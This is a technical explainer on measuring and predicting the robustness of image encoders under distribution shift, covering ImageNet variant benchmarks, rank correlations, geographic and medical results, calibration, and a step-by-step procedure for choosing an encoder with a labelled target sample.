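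At severity 4, the average class has moved farther than the distance to its nearest neighbouring class. The head still classifies 45.6% of images correctly among 1,000 classes, far more than we would expect if distance decided the prediction. Much of the movement must therefore be in directions that change the competing classes' scores about equally. The class average also doesn't show how individual images move. If half of a class's images moved one way and half moved equally far the opposite way, the average would not change even though the class had split in two. Fröhling didn't refit the head, so we don't know how much of the lost accuracy refitting could recover.

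Measures of how the classes are arranged may be more informative than distances. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) grouped the features of clean images into clusters and measured *purity*, the share of images that belong to their cluster's most common class. Across 12 classifiers, purity divided by clean accuracy closely tracked the retention rate on ImageNet-C (R² = 0.87), while distances within and between classes were not a suitable indicator. The correlation probably overstates the relationship, since both quantities are divided by clean accuracy, and all 12 networks had been trained with ImageNet labels.

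### Why the refitted accuracy isn't a robustness score

Shi and colleagues want refitted heads to become a standard way of evaluating robustness, because with the usual score, the head's mistakes count against the encoder. Their criticism is fair, but a robustness score is supposed to measure performance under an unanticipated shift. The refitted head has trained on labelled examples of the shift in the test, so its accuracy measures how well the features support adaptation to a known shift.

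Accuracy with the original head and accuracy after refitting can rank encoders differently. Suppose the encoder in the earlier example scores 50% with its original head and 75% after refitting, while a second encoder scores 60% and 70%. The first encoder is the better choice only for someone who can collect labelled images of the new kind. If these were ImageNet-R results, a paper should report the first encoder's robustness score as 50% and state separately that accuracy rises to 75% after refitting the head on 15,000 labelled renditions.

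## Judging what the scores predict about other shifts

An encoder's ImageNet-R score is its accuracy on a particular set of 30,000 renditions. Someone who wants to sort X-rays or warehouse photographs needs to know whether an encoder that does well on those renditions will also do well on their images. One way to find out is to test several encoders on both sets of images and check whether they rank in the same order.

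*Spearman's rank correlation* measures this agreement. If d is the difference between an encoder's two ranks and n is the number of encoders, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

Software can make corrupted images from any labelled photograph. If robustness to corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts, researchers would rarely need to collect new test photographs.

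Taori and colleagues checked this with complete classifiers trained for robustness or on extra data. They computed each classifier's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy beyond the usual trend, on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. They reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts in their study.

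Scores on some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with scores on natural shifts between datasets than the average score over all corruptions did. But classifiers trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so the correlation doesn't show how to improve an encoder.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-R, drew the opposite conclusion from their own experiments. They trained ResNet-50s with AugMix, which applies chains of simple random edits, and DeepAugment, which passes training images through a second network with randomly altered weights. Neither method uses the ImageNet-C corruptions. Combining the two methods cut the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C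 also helped on the team's naturally blurry photographs.

Their storefront photographs gave a different result. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Shops in North America | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
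| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |

All three methods lowered the error on renditions by at least 5 points. On French shops, two of them raised the error and the third lowered it by at most 1.3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French storefronts differ in architecture and design, which these augmentations don't imitate.

The two teams' results are compatible. Taori and colleagues also measured a large gain on ImageNet-R from combining AugMix and DeepAugment. The low correlation they found was on ImageNetV2, which differs from the original photographs mainly in how people selected the images, so training against changes in texture helps little there. What a shift changes therefore seems to matter more than whether it is artificial or natural. An ImageNet-C score is decent evidence of how a model will handle real blur, some evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar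 textures, and poor evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar buildings.

### Between the ImageNet test sets

In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) fitted linear heads to twelve ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet with different self-supervised methods, then tested them on five variants of the validation set. DINO and SwAV ranked first and second on ordinary photographs but seventh and eighth on ImageNet-R's renditions. MoCo ranked third on the photographs, 0.7 points behind DINO, but first on the renditions, 5.5 points ahead of DINO.

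The table gives rank correlations calculated from their published rankings and from results for the nine much stronger frozen encoders that Siméoni and colleagues compared.

| Pair of test sets | Twelve ResNet-50s | Nine recent encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation and ImageNetV2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary validation and ImageNet-R | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary validation and ImageNet-A | 0.77 | 0.85 |
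| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-R and ObjectNet | – | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C | – | 0.50 |
| ObjectNet and ImageNet-C | – | 0.45 |

In both groups, the ImageNetV2 ranking is almost the same as the ordinary one. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rankings also agree closely, partly because the two datasets share drawings. Among the recent encoders, the ImageNet-C ranking is unlike the others. SigLIP 2 ties for first place on ImageNet-R but is sixth on ImageNet-C, while DINOv2 is third on ImageNet-C and eighth on ObjectNet.

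The ImageNet-A results for the twelve ResNet-50s deserve little weight. All twelve score between 1.1% and 3.3%, as expected for ResNet-50s on this set, and many of the ranks depend on differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points. When Ozbulak and colleagues combined the variants with a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low scores, the encoder OBoW ranked first because of its 3.3%.

The high correlations among the recent encoders come mostly from the encoders at the top and bottom of the table. The Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 take the first three places on every test except ImageNet-C, and Franca is last on all of them. Among the other five encoders, the correlation between ImageNet-R and ObjectNet is only 0.30, and the one between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet is −0.10.

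With only nine encoders, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, and five encoders are too few to establish a correlation. Still, the results suggest that the public test sets separate strong encoders from weak ones more reliably than they rank encoders of similar quality.

A wide range of quality also helps to explain a striking recent result. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, predict how classifiers will rank on shifted images using ordinary images only. They compare a classifier's output probabilities for pairs of images and compute

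STAMP = 1 − (average squared distance for same-class pairs) / (average squared distance for different-class pairs)

A value near 1 means that the outputs depend mostly on the class and vary little within it. Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, the statistic had a rank correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ObjectNet and at least 0.9 with accuracy on four other shifted sets. The models range from ResNets to large vision transformers, so many pairs are easy to rank. Correlations of 0.66 to 0.94 remained after controlling for ordinary accuracy, so the statistic adds information beyond it. These were complete classifiers, however, and the same figures may not hold for linear probes on frozen encoders.

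### From ImageNet to actual use

Datasets from real applications usually have their own classes, so a researcher has to fit a new head before testing an encoder on them. WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2021, collects ten such datasets. Its shifts include new hospitals, new locations for wildlife cameras, and satellite images from other times and regions. The tissue images on which Miller and colleagues found no useful accuracy trend come from WILDS.

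In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), Alex Fang, Simon Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical datasets, including images from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of these datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. The study concerns ordinary ImageNet accuracy rather than scores on shifted sets, but some of those scores follow ordinary accuracy so closely that they may be unreliable predictors too.

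*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), by Megan Richards, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, makes a more direct comparison by testing nearly 100 models on household objects from around the world. As models improved on ImageNet, they gained up to 2.5 times as much accuracy on the standard shifted sets as on the geographic ones. The accuracy gap between regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

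Siméoni and colleagues ran a similar test on three generations of Meta's encoders. The scores below are percentages.

| Encoder | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

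DINOv3's score is 21.3 points, or 23%, lower for the lowest income group than for the highest. Siméoni and colleagues report a relative difference of over 14% between Europe and Africa, compared with over 17% for DINOv2.

These gaps became smaller with each generation, unlike those in the 2023 study. Three encoders from one company are much weaker evidence than nearly 100 models, but the two findings may be compatible. A very weak model can't have a large gap because it does badly everywhere, so gaps may widen as models become competent and then shrink again.

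Progress on the public suite was a poor predictor of progress for the poorest households. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, error fell by 53% on ImageNet-R and 38% on ObjectNet, but by only 7% in the low-income group. ObjectNet also consists of household objects, so similar subject matter was not enough to make its score a good predictor.

### One encoder family in the hospital

In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested frozen small, base and large versions of DINOv3 on medical images. The table gives the best DINOv3 result for each task. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

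| Task | DINOv3, AUC | Medical encoder, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest CT scans, 18 abnormalities | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Lymph-node slides, tumours | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |

On X-rays and CT scans, an encoder trained on ordinary images matched or beat the medical encoders. On whole-slide pathology, it did no better than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which reached 0.842. Liu and colleagues cut each slide, an enormous microscope scan of tissue, into 224 × 224 pixel squares, ran the frozen encoder on every square, and trained a small attention network to combine the results. They attribute the failure to features learned from ordinary images, which seem to be poor at representing the fine textures that pathologists rely on.

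This pattern would have been hard to predict from how unusual the images look, since a grey X-ray seems at least as different from a holiday photograph as a coloured tissue slide does. Model size did not help predict the scores either. The base model scored 0.805 on the slides and the small model scored 0.840, although with 129 test slides that difference may be due to chance.

Accuracy on one medical image collection predicts accuracy on another better when the task stays the same. Mahbub and Biswas tested 44 chest X-ray models on four collections from other sources. On a probit scale, accuracy on the original source correlated at 0.79 to 0.83 with accuracy on three of the new collections. The correlation was 0.45 for the fourth, where the only task was detecting pneumonia.

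Their own statistic had the same weakness. Its rank correlation was only 0.31 on the pneumonia collection, but computing it for pneumonia alone raised this to 0.66. Matching the classes therefore matters even when all the images are chest X-rays. Mixing two kinds of model may also explain part of the higher correlations, because eight frozen encoders with new heads had consistently lower STAMP scores than the fully trained networks.

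### What the suite leaves out

Some failures can't show up in the usual robustness scores at all, however many shifted ImageNet sets a researcher adds.

**New classes.** Testing whether a system can flag images outside ImageNet's classes requires separate datasets, such as ImageNet-O. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses SSB-Hard and NINCO for images that resemble ImageNet's, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O for less similar ones.

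Fitting a head for a new set of classes can also reveal differences between encoders that don't show up with ImageNet's classes. The Perception Encoder and DINOv3 score within about 2 points of each other on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. But the Perception Encoder leads 94.8% to 87.5% on street signs and 99.0% to 86.3% on a set of company logos. Siméoni and colleagues explain that DINOv3 was trained without text and has more trouble learning to recognise written characters.

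**Changed class frequencies.** If r(y) is the share of class y that a classifier gets right, its accuracy is

Σ p(y) · r(y)

where p(y) is the frequency of the class. ImageNet's validation set has exactly 50 images per class, whereas one finding may be hundreds of times as common as another in a hospital. On images from a swallowed camera capsule, the base DINOv3 model classified 77.7% of frames correctly, but the average of r(y) over the 11 classes was only 51.4%. If the classes became equally common and nothing else changed, the accuracy of the same head would therefore drop to 51.4%.

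**Calibration.** A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Top-1 accuracy can't measure this, because it depends only on which class scores highest. Suppose "toucan" scores 2 points higher than the only other plausible class, which gives it a probability of 88%. Halving all the scores leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the probability to 73%.

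Mahbub and Biswas corrected the calibration of their 27 ImageNet classifiers by dividing each model's class scores by a number fitted on ordinary photographs. The largest divisor was 1.37, and for that model, a confidence of 88% in a choice between two classes should have been about 81%. Calibration can be worse on shifted images, so anyone who relies on the confidences has to check them in the target setting.

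Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which requires accurate patch tokens as well as a good summary of the image. In videos of robotic surgery, the large DINOv3 model separated instruments from their background better than any other system in the comparison, with an overlap score of 92.2%. It was much worse at telling the types of instrument apart, scoring 64.0% compared with 76.2% for a specialised network. It failed almost completely at tracing neurons in electron-microscope images.

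Rankings can reverse when the task is to match images. The Perception Encoder beats DINOv2 on every shifted ImageNet set used to test both. But on AmsterTime, which pairs archive photographs of Amsterdam with modern street views, DINOv2 scores 48.9 and the Perception Encoder scores 23.1.

A model can have an acceptable average score while doing very badly on one group of images. When Liu and colleagues had the small DINOv3 model outline five kinds of abnormality in endoscopy images, its average overlap with the doctors' outlines was 71.5%, but the overlap was 93.9% for polyps and only 25.3% for suspicious areas. The large model had a slightly better average, 72.9%, but did worse on suspicious areas, at 23.0%. The same sort of failure can go unnoticed in published ImageNet-R and ObjectNet averages unless the researcher breaks them down by class, medium or pose.

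Accuracy on shifted images poorly predicts resistance to adversarial attacks. Among the classifiers that Taori and colleagues studied, effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks got 68.6% of ImageNet-R wrong, more than the standard ResNet-50, so choosing by accuracy on shifted images could even rule out the safer model.

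### Choosing an encoder

Public scores are most useful for shortlisting encoders. A small labelled sample from the target setting can then be used to choose among them. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Name the expected shift.** A useful description is specific, such as "the same products, photographed with older phones in Kenyan shops". It should also cover any new classes, changes in how common the classes are, and groups for which errors would be especially costly.

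2. **Discard the weak candidates.** The relevant scores are those on the public sets closest to the expected shift, such as ImageNet-C for noisy cameras or ObjectNet for unusual poses. Franca could go at this stage in most cases, because it trails the other eight encoders on every set. A gap of 2 or 3 points is no reason to discard anything. Specialised encoders such as UNI should stay on the list whatever their ImageNet scores, since those scores say little about the work they were built for.

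3. **Collect and label a sample.** The images should come from the places, devices and people that the system will serve. A random sample shows the overall accuracy, and extra images from rare groups make it possible to check those separately. If the task uses ImageNet's classes, the existing head can stay and every image is available for testing. Otherwise, some of the images have to train a new head. All images of the same patient, shop or camera location belong on one side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would make the encoder look better than it is.

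4. **Test every remaining encoder on the same images.** The heads should have the same form and the same tuning budget. If exactly one of two encoders is right on 20% of the images, the formula √(d/n) from the DINOv2 reproduction gives a 95% margin of ±3.9 points for 500 images and ±2.0 for 2,000.

5. **Compare the new ranking with the public one.** If they disagree by more than the margin, the new sample should decide. If two encoders are too close to separate, the choice can depend on speed, memory or the worst group, or the team can label more images.

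6. **Check the winner on images that played no part in choosing it.** Picking the best of several encoders slightly inflates its score on the sample. The untouched images give a fairer estimate, and the team can also use them to check calibration and accuracy in each group.

A small test set may be enough when two encoders differ widely, as they did in the pathology results. UNI classified 95.1% of the 129 test slides correctly and the small DINOv3 model 84.7%, a difference of 10.4 points. If exactly one of them was right on 20% of the slides, the margin of error on that difference is ±7.7 points, so the test set was large enough to choose UNI. Fitting the heads took another 270 labelled slides. Telling apart two encoders that differ by 2 points would take about 2,000 test slides at the same rate of disagreement, and a hospital might reasonably decide that the difference isn't worth the labelling.
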